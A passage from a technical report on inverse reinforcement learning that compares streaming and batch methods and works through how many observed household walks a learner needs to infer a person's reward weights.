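| Method and input | Home 1 | Home 2 | Office 1 | Office 2 | Lab 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARKO, detected goals and actions | 0.524 | 0.378 | 0.667 | 0.392 | 0.473 |
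| Event detector | 0.403 | 0.299 | 0.600 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Logistic regression | 0.458 | 0.297 | 0.569 | 0.323 | 0.348 |
| Recurrent network | 0.291 | 0.274 | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.455 |
| Uniform guess | 0.181 | 0.098 | 0.233 | 0.111 | 0.113 |
| DARKO, labelled actions, detected stops | 0.614 | 0.395 | 0.644 | 0.625 | 0.709 |
| DARKO, labelled goals and actions | 0.851 | 0.683 | 0.700 | 0.666 | 0.880 |
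| Same labels, no action features | 0.735 | 0.574 | 0.581 | 0.549 | 0.892 |
| Same labels, position only | 0.674 | 0.597 | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.886 |

DARKO scored highest in every environment, though by only 0.01 in Office 2 and 0.02 in Lab 1. Better input mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing the detectors' output with human labels raised DARKO's average score by 0.27. Labelled actions alone account for 0.11 of that gain, and labelled goals for the other 0.16.

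Detection errors also change the number of episodes. A false stop cuts one walk into two, and in Office 2 such errors gave DARKO more trajectories than the person had made. Anyone comparing a sensor's episode count with a bound should therefore first check how often the sensor splits walks. Giving doubtful goals less value in the planning step is a partial remedy, and it significantly improved the forecasts in 225 paired runs with artificial false goals.

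The action features record which objects the person picks up or puts down. They raised the score by 0.11 to 0.12 in both homes and both offices, but in Lab 1 the score was 0.012 higher without them. Rhinehart and Kitani attribute this to the simplicity of the lab's routines, in which the current state and the previous goal already predict the next goal well. More features are not always better, since the three position features alone scored higher than the full state without actions in three of the five environments.

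About 40 episodes per environment were enough for useful forecasts, far fewer than the bound's 1,280. Average regret, measured against the best weights in hindsight, also fell towards zero in the recordings. The bound can't explain these good results, because even its tighter form allows an average regret of 1.41 after 40 episodes with 40 features, which is about the loss from guessing uniformly among four actions (log 4 = 1.39).

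DARKO can't forecast a goal it has never seen, so some misses were unavoidable at any learning speed. Each environment had at least six goals, so at least six of the 40 or so episodes ended somewhere new. DARKO also predicted how long each walk would last, with a median error that ranged from 6% in the lab to 35% in Home 2. In both homes, a simple lookup of the most similar earlier walk was slightly more accurate.

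### Keeping a running average when part of the flat is hidden

DARKO takes one step from the latest episode and then discards it. Arora and colleagues instead keep a summary of all the episodes. In each session of their method, incremental IRL, the learner updates its average feature counts,

new average = (n_old × old average + n_new × average of the new episodes) / (n_old + n_new)

and then adjusts the weights until the policy they imply produces the same averages. If the discounted time in the kitchen averaged 4.0 over 30 walks and comes to 6.2 in the next, the new average is 4.07. The learner can stop once a session hardly changes the likelihood ("Decide when to stop and check a claimed number").

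The method also works when a sensor covers only part of the flat. The learner uses its current weights to sample plausible versions of the hidden steps, computes the averages from the completed walks, refits the weights, and repeats until the weights converge. When this is combined with the running average, the stored average includes hidden steps sampled with older, worse weights. The update formula never revises those samples, although they become a smaller share of the total as new walks arrive.

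For fully visible walks, Arora and colleagues bound how much log-likelihood the learner loses by using its own weights instead of the true ones. The loss is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where

δ = 2d × exp(−nε²(1 − γ)²/(2d²))

Solving for the number of trajectories n and inserting the flat's values (d = 6, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05) gives

n = 2d² × ln(2d/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)
= 2 × 36 × ln(240) / (0.01 × 0.01)
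= 72 × 5.48 / 0.0001 ≈ 3.9 million

At one walk a minute, day and night, that would take seven and a half years.

*Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2019) restates the theorem with the same count and shows more clearly where it comes from. The proof first requires every feature average, on a scale from 0 to 1, to be estimated to within ε(1 − γ)/(2d) = 0.00083. It then assumes that all six errors change the likelihood in the same direction and last for the whole discounted future. Estimating an average that precisely takes millions of walks, however the learner uses it.

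Read literally, the theorem is also much weaker than the number makes it seem, because it compares the learned weights with the true weights on the same walks that the learner fitted. Weights that maximise the likelihood of those walks can't give them a lower likelihood than the true weights do, even after one walk. The 3.9 million is therefore best read as the amount of data needed for very precise feature averages, and it's a poor estimate of how long to watch someone.

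A table in the 2019 paper lists only 239 trajectories for a robot patrol with six features and γ = 0.99, at 80% confidence and with part of the patrol hidden. But the theorem multiplies that row's error of 0.075 by 4d/(1 − γ), so it only guarantees a log-likelihood loss of at most 4 × 6 × 0.075/0.01 = 180. Under the 2018 formula, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 with the same γ and 95% confidence would take about 395 million fully visible trajectories.

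*I2RL* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2020), a later journal version, adds a regret theorem. If the learner tightens its tolerance for matching the feature averages to c/i in session i, its average regret over T sessions falls in proportion to (log T)/T. Confidence in this result depends on the data growing fast enough. For the flat with c = 1, keeping δ at 0.05 in session i takes about 274i² trajectories in total, or 27,400 by the tenth session. The paper's patrol experiments used one walk per session, and with that little data the theorem gives no confidence in the result.

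### What incremental IRL achieved on patrol

In the patrol experiment, a simulated robot watches two guards from a fixed spot and then tries to reach a goal without either of them seeing it. It infers the guards' reward to predict where they will be. The guards' world has 124 states, four actions and six features. Arora and colleagues varied how much of the patrol the robot could see, compared incremental IRL with a batch version that fits all the data at once, and averaged each data point over 100 trials.

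The two versions learned about equally well from the same trajectories, both with 30% and with 70% of the patrol visible, although the incremental one was slightly worse at first. The plots end at about 25 trajectories of five state-action pairs each. The incremental version was faster, reaching a fourfold speedup as the data grew.

The robot had limited time to learn and plan, so this speed determined whether it reached its goal. The incremental version succeeded in about 65% of runs at full visibility, while the batch version never exceeded 40%. The batch version ran out of time in more than half of the runs at low visibility and in 10% at full visibility. Updating after each episode therefore saved computation but did not reduce the number of episodes needed. Someone with enough computing time to refit from scratch every evening would need to watch the flat for just as long.

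Twenty-five short trajectories sufficed here, though the formula gives hundreds of millions, because the guards were programs that kept walking back and forth and only two of their six weights were nonzero. Arora and colleagues also measured whether the learner predicted the guards' actions and how much value the learned policy lost, both of which are easier to get right than the weights.

The 2019 paper also tests the method on a larger simulated patrol with 192 states, of which the learner saw 32%. The incremental version again matched the batch version's accuracy in much less time. On physical robots that saw less than 30% of the patrol, it got past the guards more often than the batch version did, but Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the overall success rate was not high. They also adapted GAIL, a neural-network imitation method, to learn online. It predicted the guards' actions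 correctly in at most 52% of states even with full visibility, and hidden steps slowed its learning more.

### Updating before an episode ends

A robot that must open the right door can't always wait for the walk to finish. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) updates the reward estimate after every step of an ongoing trajectory.

When only part of an episode has been seen, Liu and Zhu's method, MERIT-IRL, uses the learner's policy to fill in the remaining steps. If the person has just picked up the cup on the third of ten steps, the policy fills in the other seven. MERIT-IRL then compares this completed walk with a full walk that the policy generates from the start. Comparing only the first three steps of each walk would treat the third step as the end of the episode and leave out anything the person might do with the cup. After the comparison, the weights move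 towards the features of the completed walk, much as in DARKO. As the real walk gets longer, the filled-in part matters less.

One unfinished walk is very little data, so MERIT-IRL also penalises weights that differ from initial weights learned on related tasks. These tasks have the same states, actions and transition probabilities as the new one, but different rewards. In the flat, this would mean having already studied other people living in the same rooms.

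Neural-network rewards can make the loss non-convex, so an algorithm may settle on weights that are only locally good. For this case, Liu and Zhu bound the local regret. This is the sum, over all steps, of the squared length of the average gradient of the losses so far, taken at the current weights. Each term is small when small changes to the weights would hardly improve the fit, even if much better weights exist elsewhere. Liu and Zhu prove that local regret over T steps grows no faster than √T + log T + √T log T. For linear rewards, they prove that ordinary regret grows no faster than log T.

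Neither bound gives a number of episodes, because T counts the steps of a single trajectory. The bounds are also weak evidence of learning, because MERIT-IRL multiplies the loss at step t by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a learner that always gave each of the flat's four actions a probability of 1/4 would have a total prediction loss of at most 10 × log 4 = 13.9, and the penalty for straying from the prior would also be bounded. Its regret would therefore stay bounded even though it never learned anything. The average local regret also shrinks for fixed weights if the gradients are bounded, because their discounted sum is then bounded and the definition divides it by the number of steps.

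The experiments are therefore the better evidence. In three simulated robot tasks, the demonstrator tried to hold a target speed for 1,000 steps, and the learner had prior experience from 50 related tasks with other target speeds. For the HalfCheetah robot, MERIT-IRL performed about as well as the demonstrator after 400 steps. Without the prior it needed more than 900, and the obvious approach failed even with the full trajectory. The final scores, averaged over ten test tasks (higher is better), were:

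| Task | Demonstrator | MERIT-IRL | Without the prior | Obvious approach, with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −182 | −215 | −387 | −548 |
| Walker | −634 | −655 | −892 | −962 |
| Hopper | −422 | −477 | −670 | −691 |
| Stock trading | 403 | 387 | 257 | 192 |

In the stock trading task, a simulated investor with a hidden tolerance for risk traded 30 real stocks over the 252 trading days of 2021. MERIT-IRL matched the investor's results after 140 days. Liu and Zhu also simulated a gunman moving through a building to a target 140 steps away. The learned reward pinpointed the target after 80 steps, and the policy learned from it then reached the target every time.

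These learners needed less than one episode, but the episodes were long. The 400 steps for HalfCheetah contain as many actions as 40 walks in the flat. The count also excludes the data behind the prior, which came from 50 tasks, each with one training trajectory and a larger set for evaluation. The results without the prior are more relevant to an installer who has never observed anyone else in the flat.

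### Streaming updates for neural-network rewards

DARKO and incremental IRL both need someone to choose the features. Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the weighted sum with a small neural network and still update it after each new piece of data, without storing the old ones. Their method, RDIRL, learns a cost, which is the negative of a reward:

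new parameters = old parameters − P × (cost gradient of the demonstration − cost gradient of a sample from the learner's policy)

This method makes the same comparison as DARKO but replaces the single step size λ with a matrix P. The matrix accumulates information about the loss's curvature in each direction, so the method takes smaller steps where the curvature is high and needs no hand-tuned learning rate.

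The benefit doesn't apply to the flat's linear reward, which has no curvature, so P grows by a fixed amount at every update. With the published settings, the step size starts at 0.01 and doubles after 100 updates. If the person makes mistakes, the weights would keep jumping after each walk instead of settling. DARKO's guarantee, however, depends on smaller steps for longer runs.

Ghanem and colleagues tested RDIRL against five other methods in simulated control tasks, but they give no bound on the number of episodes needed. They scored each method by its average reward over all training episodes, as a share of the demonstrator's. RDIRL scored 0.99 on CartPole (balancing a pole) against 0.95 for the best alternative, and 0.68 on MountainCar (driving out of a valley) against 0.25. On Hopper the difference was negligible (0.803 against 0.799). In another test, the learner inferred the goal of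 a simulated radar that was chasing it, and RDIRL's average reward was more than twice that of the next best method.

RDIRL converged on CartPole in a single episode. However, each control task replays one recorded trajectory of the demonstrator in every episode, so later episodes add computation but no new behaviour. RDIRL also updates at each of the 150 steps in a CartPole episode, while the other methods make 15 passes at the end. Its quick convergence is good evidence that it extracts a usable reward from one recording of a consistent, trained program, but doesn't show much about how many different demonstrations a learner needs to tell a person's habits from their mistakes.

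## Calculate how many watched episodes are needed

Suppose a sensor in the flat has recorded n complete, independent walks. The learner can study them all together but can't ask for more. A streaming learner never has more information than this after n walks, so we can judge streaming methods against what this learner can achieve.

### The classic bound, step by step

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound for a learner whose policy should earn at most ε less than the person does, measured by the person's own unknown reward. They assume a linear reward with features between 0 and 1 and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The absolute values of the flat's weights (0.5, 0.3 and −0.1) sum to 0.9, so they qualify.

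If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals, such as expected time in the kitchen. A policy with the same feature totals as the person therefore has the same value, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for such a policy. It finds the weights under which the person outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is small. Abbeel and Ng point out that these weights may never match the person's.

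The data serve only to estimate the person's feature totals, and the number of walks follows in four steps:

1. Divide each feature total by its largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), so that it lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over n walks is off by more than τ with probability at most 2 exp(−2nτ²).
2. Add up this probability over all d features. The chance that any of them is off by more than τ is at most 2d exp(−2nτ²), which must not exceed δ.
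3. Convert the error in single features into the length of the whole error vector, which is at most √d times the largest entry.
4. Reserve half of ε for the algorithm, which stops before it matches the averages exactly. This leaves τ = ε(1 − γ)/(2√d), or 0.002 for the flat.

Solving for n gives the formula in their theorem:

n ≥ 2d/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2d/δ)
= 12/(0.1 × 0.1)² × ln(240)
= 120,000 × 5.48 ≈ 660,000

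The incremental IRL bound of 3.9 million is six times as high because it has d² where this one has d. The discounted version needs walks of about 44 steps before the remaining steps contribute less than ε. But undiscounted feature totals over ten steps have the same range as the discounted totals, 0 to 10, so this bound also holds for the flat's ten-step walks.

### Why the classic bound is so loose

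Going from single features to the length of the error vector multiplies the number of walks needed by d. Brown and Niekum (2017) note in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, the worst reward puts all its weight on the feature with the largest gap, so the loss can't exceed that gap. A learner that minimises the largest gap needs 110,000 walks instead of 660,000.

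Reserving half of ε multiplies the number of episodes by another factor of four, but this isn't necessary in the flat. If every walk starts in the same state and every action works as intended, a robot can repeat any recorded walk. Picking recorded walks at random then reproduces their averages exactly, which reduces the number of episodes needed to 27,400.

Most of what remains comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for a person who spends half of all walks entirely in the kitchen and the other half entirely elsewhere. The bound also covers every possible reward at once, but the person has only one. For a learner that matches the averages exactly, the loss is just the sampling error in the person's average reward. If the total reward of a walk has a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of n walks has a standard error of 1.5/√n. With 95% confidence, the error stays below 0.1 when

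n ≥ (1.96 × 1.5/0.1)² ≈ 860

The standard deviation depends on the unknown weights, but after a few dozen walks an installer can compute it for several plausible sets of weights and use the largest value. The target loss of 0.1 is strict, at 1% of the largest possible total. Allowing a loss of 1 divides all of these numbers by 100, though the last would then be too small for the normal approximation used to calculate it.

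Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a 128 × 128 grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99. The formula requires about a billion trajectories for ε = 0.1 in this setting, but the learner came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few. It needed even fewer when it knew in advance which features had nonzero weights.

In a driving simulator, two minutes of demonstration were enough to reproduce each of five driving styles. The learned reward weights were less reliable. The careful driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the weights for the two lanes were 0.0078 and 0.0077.

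Brown and Niekum measured the gap on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features and γ = 0.9. They drew many rewards that were plausible given the demonstrations and computed how much the learner's policy would lose under each. From these losses they calculated a limit that should hold for 95% of plausible rewards. After one demonstration of 100 steps, the limit averaged 0.94, and the true loss stayed below it in 98% of trials. A refined version of Abbeel and Ng's bound needs 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee the same limit. After nine demonstrations, that bound was still 47.5, although no policy in these grids can lose more than 10. But Brown and Niekum's limit is a weaker guarantee, because it depends on a prior over rewards and a model of the person's errors.

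### The min-max loss and maximum likelihood

Abbeel and Ng's count is for performance. For the weights themselves, the best current results come from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, whose demonstrator maximises reward plus 1/β times a bonus for randomness. The learner picks the weights θ that minimise

loss(θ) = (highest reward plus bonus that any policy can earn under θ) − (average total reward of the recorded walks under θ)

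The name "min-max" comes from minimising, over the weights, an expression that contains a maximum over policies. If the kitchen's weight is too low, raising it increases the second term faster than the first, so the loss falls. The loss stops falling when the policy for θ spends as much time in the kitchen as the person did. The slope of the loss is the expected feature totals minus the recorded ones, the same comparison DARKO makes after each walk.

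This loss depends on the recorded walks only through their average feature totals. A streaming learner that keeps six running averages, as incremental IRL does for fully visible walks, can therefore compute exactly the same estimate as a learner that stores every walk.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that with unlimited data, minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the person's actions. With a finite number of walks, the two still agree if nothing in the environment is random. Otherwise they differ, because a walk's total reward also depends on luck. If half of all attempts to pick up the cup fail, a person who has a run of failures will carry it less than they wanted to. The min-max learner then lowers the cup's weight because the total for the cup is low. Maximising the likelihood corrects for this bad luck, because the likelihood depends on what the person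 tried to do in each state.

But maximising the likelihood can be hard in a random environment. The min-max loss is convex, so a learner that keeps reducing it will reach the minimum. The likelihood loss may not be convex, so the same learner could get stuck before reaching the minimum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example with two states and two steps in which the loss is 1.29 at one set of weights, 1.48 at another, and 1.64 halfway between them. They leave open whether any method for random environments is both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

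If only the starting state varies, the learner can easily make the two losses agree again by computing the expected feature totals from the starting states it recorded, instead of from their long-run frequencies.

### Why curvature gives a faster rate

A single choice is enough to show where the faster rate comes from. Let β = 1, and let w be the value of going to the kitchen minus the value of going to the living room. If the person chose the kitchen in a share p of n walks, the loss is

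loss(w) = log(1 + exp(w)) − p × w

Suppose the true w is 1, so the person chooses the kitchen 73% of the time. In 100 walks, the recorded share of kitchen choices will typically differ from 0.73 by 0.044. This error changes the slope of the loss curve by the same amount.

A simple proof uses the largest change that such a tilt could make to the loss anywhere. If w may lie between −2 and 2, that change is about 0.09, and it shrinks as 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that earlier results for the excess loss (the true loss at the estimated weights minus the lowest true loss) had this slower rate.

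The loss is bowl-shaped, however, so tilting it moves its lowest point only slightly. The curvature at the bottom is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197, so the minimum moves by 0.044/0.197 = 0.23. Near the bottom, the excess loss is half the curvature times the square of this shift, or 0.005. With 400 walks, the shift is 0.11 and the excess loss is 0.00125. Quadrupling the data has halved the error in the weight and quartered the excess loss.

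The excess loss and the squared error in the weights therefore both shrink at the "fast rate" of 1/n. The performance loss in Abbeel and Ng's bound shrinks only as 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as much data, while reducing the excess loss tenfold takes 10 times as much.

### An error weighted by how much the walks differ

With several features, the bowl is steep in some directions and shallow in others. The matrix of curvatures is the Hessian, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use it to weight the error. If every walk starts in the same state and actions always work, the weighted error has a concrete meaning:

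squared error = β × (variance, over the person's walks, of the total reward under the estimated weights minus the total reward under the true weights)

For β = 1, an error of 0.1 means that the difference in a walk's total reward between the two sets of weights has a standard deviation of 0.1. A difference that is the same for every walk doesn't add to the error, because it doesn't change how walks compare.

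For large n, the squared error averages d/(βn), which is 6/n for the flat. To hold it below a limit with 95% confidence, the 6 has to be replaced by 12.6, the matching percentile of a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom. The number of walks then depends on which quantity must be 0.1:

- A squared error of 0.1 takes 12.6/0.1 = 126 walks.
- An error of 0.1, which is a squared error of 0.01, takes 1,260 walks.

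Individual weights can be much less accurate than the weighted error suggests. Ignoring overlap between features, the typical error in one weight is 1/(β√n) divided by the standard deviation of that feature's total per walk. If time in the kitchen has a standard deviation of three steps, about 11 walks bring the error in its weight down to 0.1. If the person enters the study for a single step in one walk out of 50, the standard deviation is 0.14, and reaching the same error in the study's weight takes about 5,100 walks. A mistake about such a rare event barely changes the weighted error, just as it barely changes DARKO's average regret.

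Inferring a reward can also take fewer walks than copying the person directly. A learner that estimated a separate probability for each action in each state at each step would have to find up to 20 × 10 × 3 = 600 numbers instead of six, so it would need up to 100 times as many walks to predict equally well. This advantage depends on six features being enough to describe what the person wants.

### What the theorems guarantee

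The figures of 126 and 1,260 are large-n approximations that treat the curvature as constant over all likely estimates. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a bound for finite n, using a limit on how quickly the curvature can change as the weights move, a property called pseudo-self-concordance. At most four of the flat's features can be active at once, so the feature totals of a ten-step walk form a vector of length at most 20. With β = 1, this means the curvature can change by at most a factor of e when the weights move by 0.025.

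The bound applies only once the estimate is within roughly that distance of the truth. With the constants from the proof, this requires about 710,000/λ walks, where λ is the smallest curvature in any direction. If λ is set to 1 for simplicity, the guaranteed squared error is already 0.0003 after those 710,000 walks. A second version of the theorem works for any n but has larger constants, and it needs 5.7 million walks to guarantee a squared error of 0.1. It needs fewer walks for predictions, guaranteeing after about 73,000 that the expected log-probability of a walk is within 0.1 of its value under the true weights. Under the large-n approximation, the average gap falls to 0.1 after 30 walks.

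Randomness in the environment can raise all of these numbers for the min-max learner. The 6 in 6/n then grows by an amount that depends on how much luck affects the feature totals. Its upper limit is 20²/λ, or 400 for λ = 1.

No method can improve on the upper bound's rate, because the lower bound shrinks at the same rate. However small the region known to contain the true weights, some weights in it give any estimator a squared error of at least c × d/(βn) with probability one half, once n is large enough, where c is about 0.00014. For the flat, the lower bound is 0.0009/n, which doesn't rule out a squared error of 0.1 after a single walk, so it doesn't help in deciding how long to watch.

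The large-n approximation is the best of these tools for planning, provided that someone checks it. A simple check is to simulate walks from the estimated weights, refit the weights to those walks, and see how far the new estimates scatter. If they scatter much more than the approximation predicts, n is too small for the approximation to be reliable.

### When the features leave something out

If the person's favourite room is the bedroom, which is not among the six features, the learner can represent this only by lowering the weights of the kitchen, living room and study. It would then also predict that the person likes the fifth room, which has no feature either. More walks would make these weights more precise but would not correct this error.

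Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem shows that in this case the estimate approaches the weights whose predicted walks are closest to the person's, and the squared distance to those weights still shrinks as 1/n. Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average amount by which the log-probability of a walk under the person's true behaviour exceeds its log-probability under the model. The estimate's divergence is at most that of the best available weights plus a sampling error that shrinks as n grows.

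We can then tell when more watching stops being worthwhile. With six features, the sampling error is about d/(2n) = 3/n. If the best weights still leave an error of 0.05 per walk, the two errors are equal at 60 walks. By 600 walks, over 90% of the remaining error comes from the missing feature, so adding a bedroom feature would help far more than another month of data.

Maximum likelihood has a separate guarantee that needs no minimum number of walks but also depends on the largest ratio of the person's probability for a walk to the model's. That ratio can be infinite even when the average divergence is small.

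### Recovering every feasible reward from full episodes

The number changes again if the learner wants the whole feasible reward set and doesn't know how the flat works. Zhao and colleagues prove a theorem for a learner that has only complete walks by the demonstrator. Their algorithm estimates both the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's actions from these walks. The theorem measures error by the reward mapping, but only along the demonstrator's own walks. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of walks is

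n ≈ H³S log N/ε² + H²S(A + H log N)/ε

Here log N measures how many different value functions the learner must allow for, and without further restrictions it is at most of order S. With log N = 20 and ε = 1, the first term is 1,000 × 20 × 20 = 400,000 and the second is 100 × 20 × (4 + 200) = 408,000. The total is about 800,000, so quoting only the first term, as people often do because it dominates for small ε, would miss half of it. At ε = 0.1, the total is 44 million, and the second term contributes only 9%.

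If the learner considers only the 729 candidate rewards from the earlier example, log N falls to 6.6 and the total at ε = 1 falls to about 270,000. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound for learning from fixed data is of order H²S × min(S, A)/ε². For the flat at ε = 1, this is 8,000, again leaving out the constant factor.

The formula also contains a coverage factor, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1 when all the data come from the demonstrator. That value fits their definition if the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state and step. If the demonstrator sometimes takes every action, the factor can be as high as A = 4, which would raise the total to 3.2 million, although the feasible set is of no use for such a person anyway.

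The learner needs nearly all of these walks to learn the environment. If it already knows the transition probabilities and the person always takes the same route, a single walk brings the error along that route to zero. So the 800,000 figure is a poor guide for a streaming learner that has a map of the flat. Zhao and colleagues' theorem for learners that act and ask is under "Calculate the number when the learner can explore and ask".

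### Flexible policies and one long recording

In real sensor data, each walk depends on the one before. For example, someone who has just made tea is less likely to go straight back to the kitchen. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of data. Its learner receives one long chain of states and actions from the same kind of noisy person that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume.

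The method first estimates the person's action probabilities by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on complicated policies. It then selects one of the rewards that fit these probabilities, using a least-squares criterion that gives more weight to situations the person is often in.

Belomestny and colleagues prove that the error in the selected reward is small when the error in the action probabilities is small. The error in the action probabilities depends on the amount of data and on how many meaningfully different policies the policy class contains. The class can be very flexible, and they work out the case of neural networks that represent smooth action values. They also give a method for unknown transition probabilities, with a separate error term for each approximation. Their approach needs no list of features, so the missing bedroom feature would not be a problem. But flexible classes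 usually need much more data than six weights do, and we can't calculate a single number of episodes for the flat without choosing a policy class.

The simpler calculations can be roughly corrected for dependence between walks. If the total rewards of neighbouring walks have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further walk, the variance of the average is (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 times as large as it would be for independent walks. Matching the person's performance then takes about 2,600 walks instead of 860. If a high-reward walk tends to precede a low-reward one, the correlation is negative and fewer than 860 walks are enough.

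### The numbers side by side

All figures are for the flat, with 95% confidence where the method specifies a confidence level.

| Source | Main assumptions | Target | Rate | Walks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Linear reward, known transitions | Total reward within 0.1 of the person's | Error falls as 1/√n | 660,000 |
| Same target, using the measured variation | Also a fixed start, actions that always work, and a standard deviation of 1.5 | Total reward within 0.1 of the person's | Error falls as 1/√n | About 860 |
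| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, large-n approximation | Linear reward, β = 1, known transitions, fixed start, actions that always work | Hessian-weighted error in the weights | Squared error falls as 1/n | 126 for a squared error of 0.1, or 1,260 for an error of 0.1 |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, proved guarantee | The same, with smallest curvature λ = 1 | Hessian-weighted error in the weights | Squared error falls as 1/n | 710,000 for either |
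| Zhao and colleagues | A person who never errs, unknown transitions | Reward mapping within 1 along the person's walks | Error falls as 1/√n for small ε | About 800,000, without constants and logarithms |
| Belomestny and colleagues | One long recording, flexible policy class | One selected reward | Depends on the policy class | No single number |

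## Account for how often informative actions occur and how closely they track the goal

A hundred walks are weak evidence of what a person wants if they would have taken most of them whatever their goal. Suppose an installer needs to know whether the person in the flat prefers to sit in the kitchen or in the study. An empty-handed walk to the living room is equally likely whichever room they prefer. A walk with a cup is more informative, because the person tends to carry it to the room where they plan to sit. The number of walks needed depends on how often the person carries the cup and how reliably they take it to the room they prefer.

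### A model with two objectives

In the simplest model, the person has one of two equally likely objectives, which never changes, and episodes are independent. An informative action occurs in a fraction q of episodes, at most once in each, and points to the true objective with probability (1 + ρ)/2. At ρ = 1 it is always right, and at ρ = 0 it is no better than a coin toss. The model and the numbers computed from it are original to this report, not published results.

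An upper bound on the error after n episodes follows in four steps:

1. One episode has three possible outcomes: cup to the kitchen, cup to the study, or no cup. If the person prefers the kitchen, their probabilities are q(1 + ρ)/2, q(1 − ρ)/2 and 1 − q. If the person prefers the study, the first two change places.
2. The best learner picks the objective under which the recorded episodes are more probable. Its chance of error is half the sum, over all possible recordings, of the smaller of the two probabilities.
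3. The smaller of two numbers is never larger than the square root of their product. For one episode, these square roots add up to 1 − q + q√(1 − ρ²).
4. Because the episodes are independent, the sum for n episodes is the nth power of the sum for one.

The result is

error ≤ ½ × (1 − q(1 − √(1 − ρ²)))ⁿ

To bring the error down to 5%, the learner needs

n ≥ ln(10) / −ln(1 − q(1 − √(1 − ρ²)))

| q | ρ | How often the action points the right way | Episodes from the bound | Episodes by direct calculation |
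|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 90% | 11 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 90% | 57 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 60% | 227 | About 130 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 60% | 1,139 | About 670 |

The last column is calculated for the best learner, which takes a majority vote of the informative actions and tosses a coin if there is a tie. The bound is 1.5 to 1.7 times the number of episodes needed, a small excess by the standards of this subject.

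A weak link between the action and the goal increases the number of episodes needed more than rarity does. Making the action five times rarer multiplies the number by five, but making ρ four times smaller multiplies it by twenty. For small ρ the formula is close to 4.6/(qρ²), so halving q doubles the number and halving ρ quadruples it. An action that occurs in one episode out of 50 and always indicates the correct goal requires about as many episodes (114) as one that occurs in every episode and indicates the correct goal 60% of the time (113). An installer with a spare sensor should therefore consider using it to detect an action the person takes rarely but for only one reason.

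For a Boltzmann-rational person choosing between two options, ρ equals tanh(β × difference in value / 2). If the difference is 0.5, ρ is 0.46 at β = 2 and 0.99 at β = 10. ρ can also be low for someone who never errs, for example if they sometimes take the cup to the study to water a plant.

### When the two-objective model is too simple

In the model, the person carries the cup equally often under both objectives. If the frequencies differ, a walk without the cup is also evidence. Suppose someone who prefers the kitchen carries the cup in 50% of walks and someone who prefers the study does so in 30%. A learner that only counts these walks, and ignores where the cup goes, needs about 108 episodes, fewer than the 227 needed at q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2.

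The number of episodes grows slowly with the number of candidate objectives. If N objectives are equally likely, and every pair is at least as easy to tell apart as the two in the model, the ½ in the bound becomes (N − 1)/2. For the 729 candidate rewards used earlier, this multiplies the number of episodes by just under four, from 11 to 40, or from 227 to 876. The number depends mostly on the pair that is hardest to tell apart, so candidates that differ too little to change what a robot would do should be merged before the bound is applied.

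In a real video from Rhinehart and Kitani, DARKO gave the bedroom and the kitchen roughly equal probability until the user picked up a mug, then clearly favoured the kitchen. This fits the gain from action features in DARKO's ablation. Picking up the mug was informative about where that walk would end, but it doesn't help separate two sets of weights if people with either set would take the mug to the kitchen equally often. A good forecast late in a walk therefore doesn't prove that q and ρ are high for the installer's question.

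### Features that never vary or always vary together

The same problem arises with weights instead of objectives. Suppose the kitchen has a true weight of 0.5 and the cup 0.3, and on each walk the person can only carry the cup to the kitchen or stay away from both. Ignoring any penalty for walking, the trip has a reward of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so at β = 1 the person makes it 69% of the time.

The weights (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) also predict 69%, as does any other pair that adds up to 0.8. More walks make the estimate of the sum more precise but provide no evidence about how to divide it. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the cup and the kitchen stay together. But if a robot could bring the cup to the study, a step there with the cup would be worth 0.3, 0 or 0.8 under the three pairs.

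Now suppose the cup is in the dishwasher on 2% of walks, and on those walks the person chooses between going to the kitchen without the cup there and staying away. Only these walks help distinguish the kitchen's weight from the cup's. It takes about 430 of them, or about 21,000 walks in all, to bring the typical error in the kitchen's weight down to 0.1, while the sum of the two weights reaches the same accuracy after about 480 walks. Hiding the cup every other day would be much quicker than waiting for it to be in the dishwasher ("Choose the demonstrations that teach most").

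The large-n approximation that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take from classical statistics gives a general correction. In a flat where every walk starts in the same state and actions always work, overlap multiplies the number of walks needed for a weight by

1/(1 − R²)

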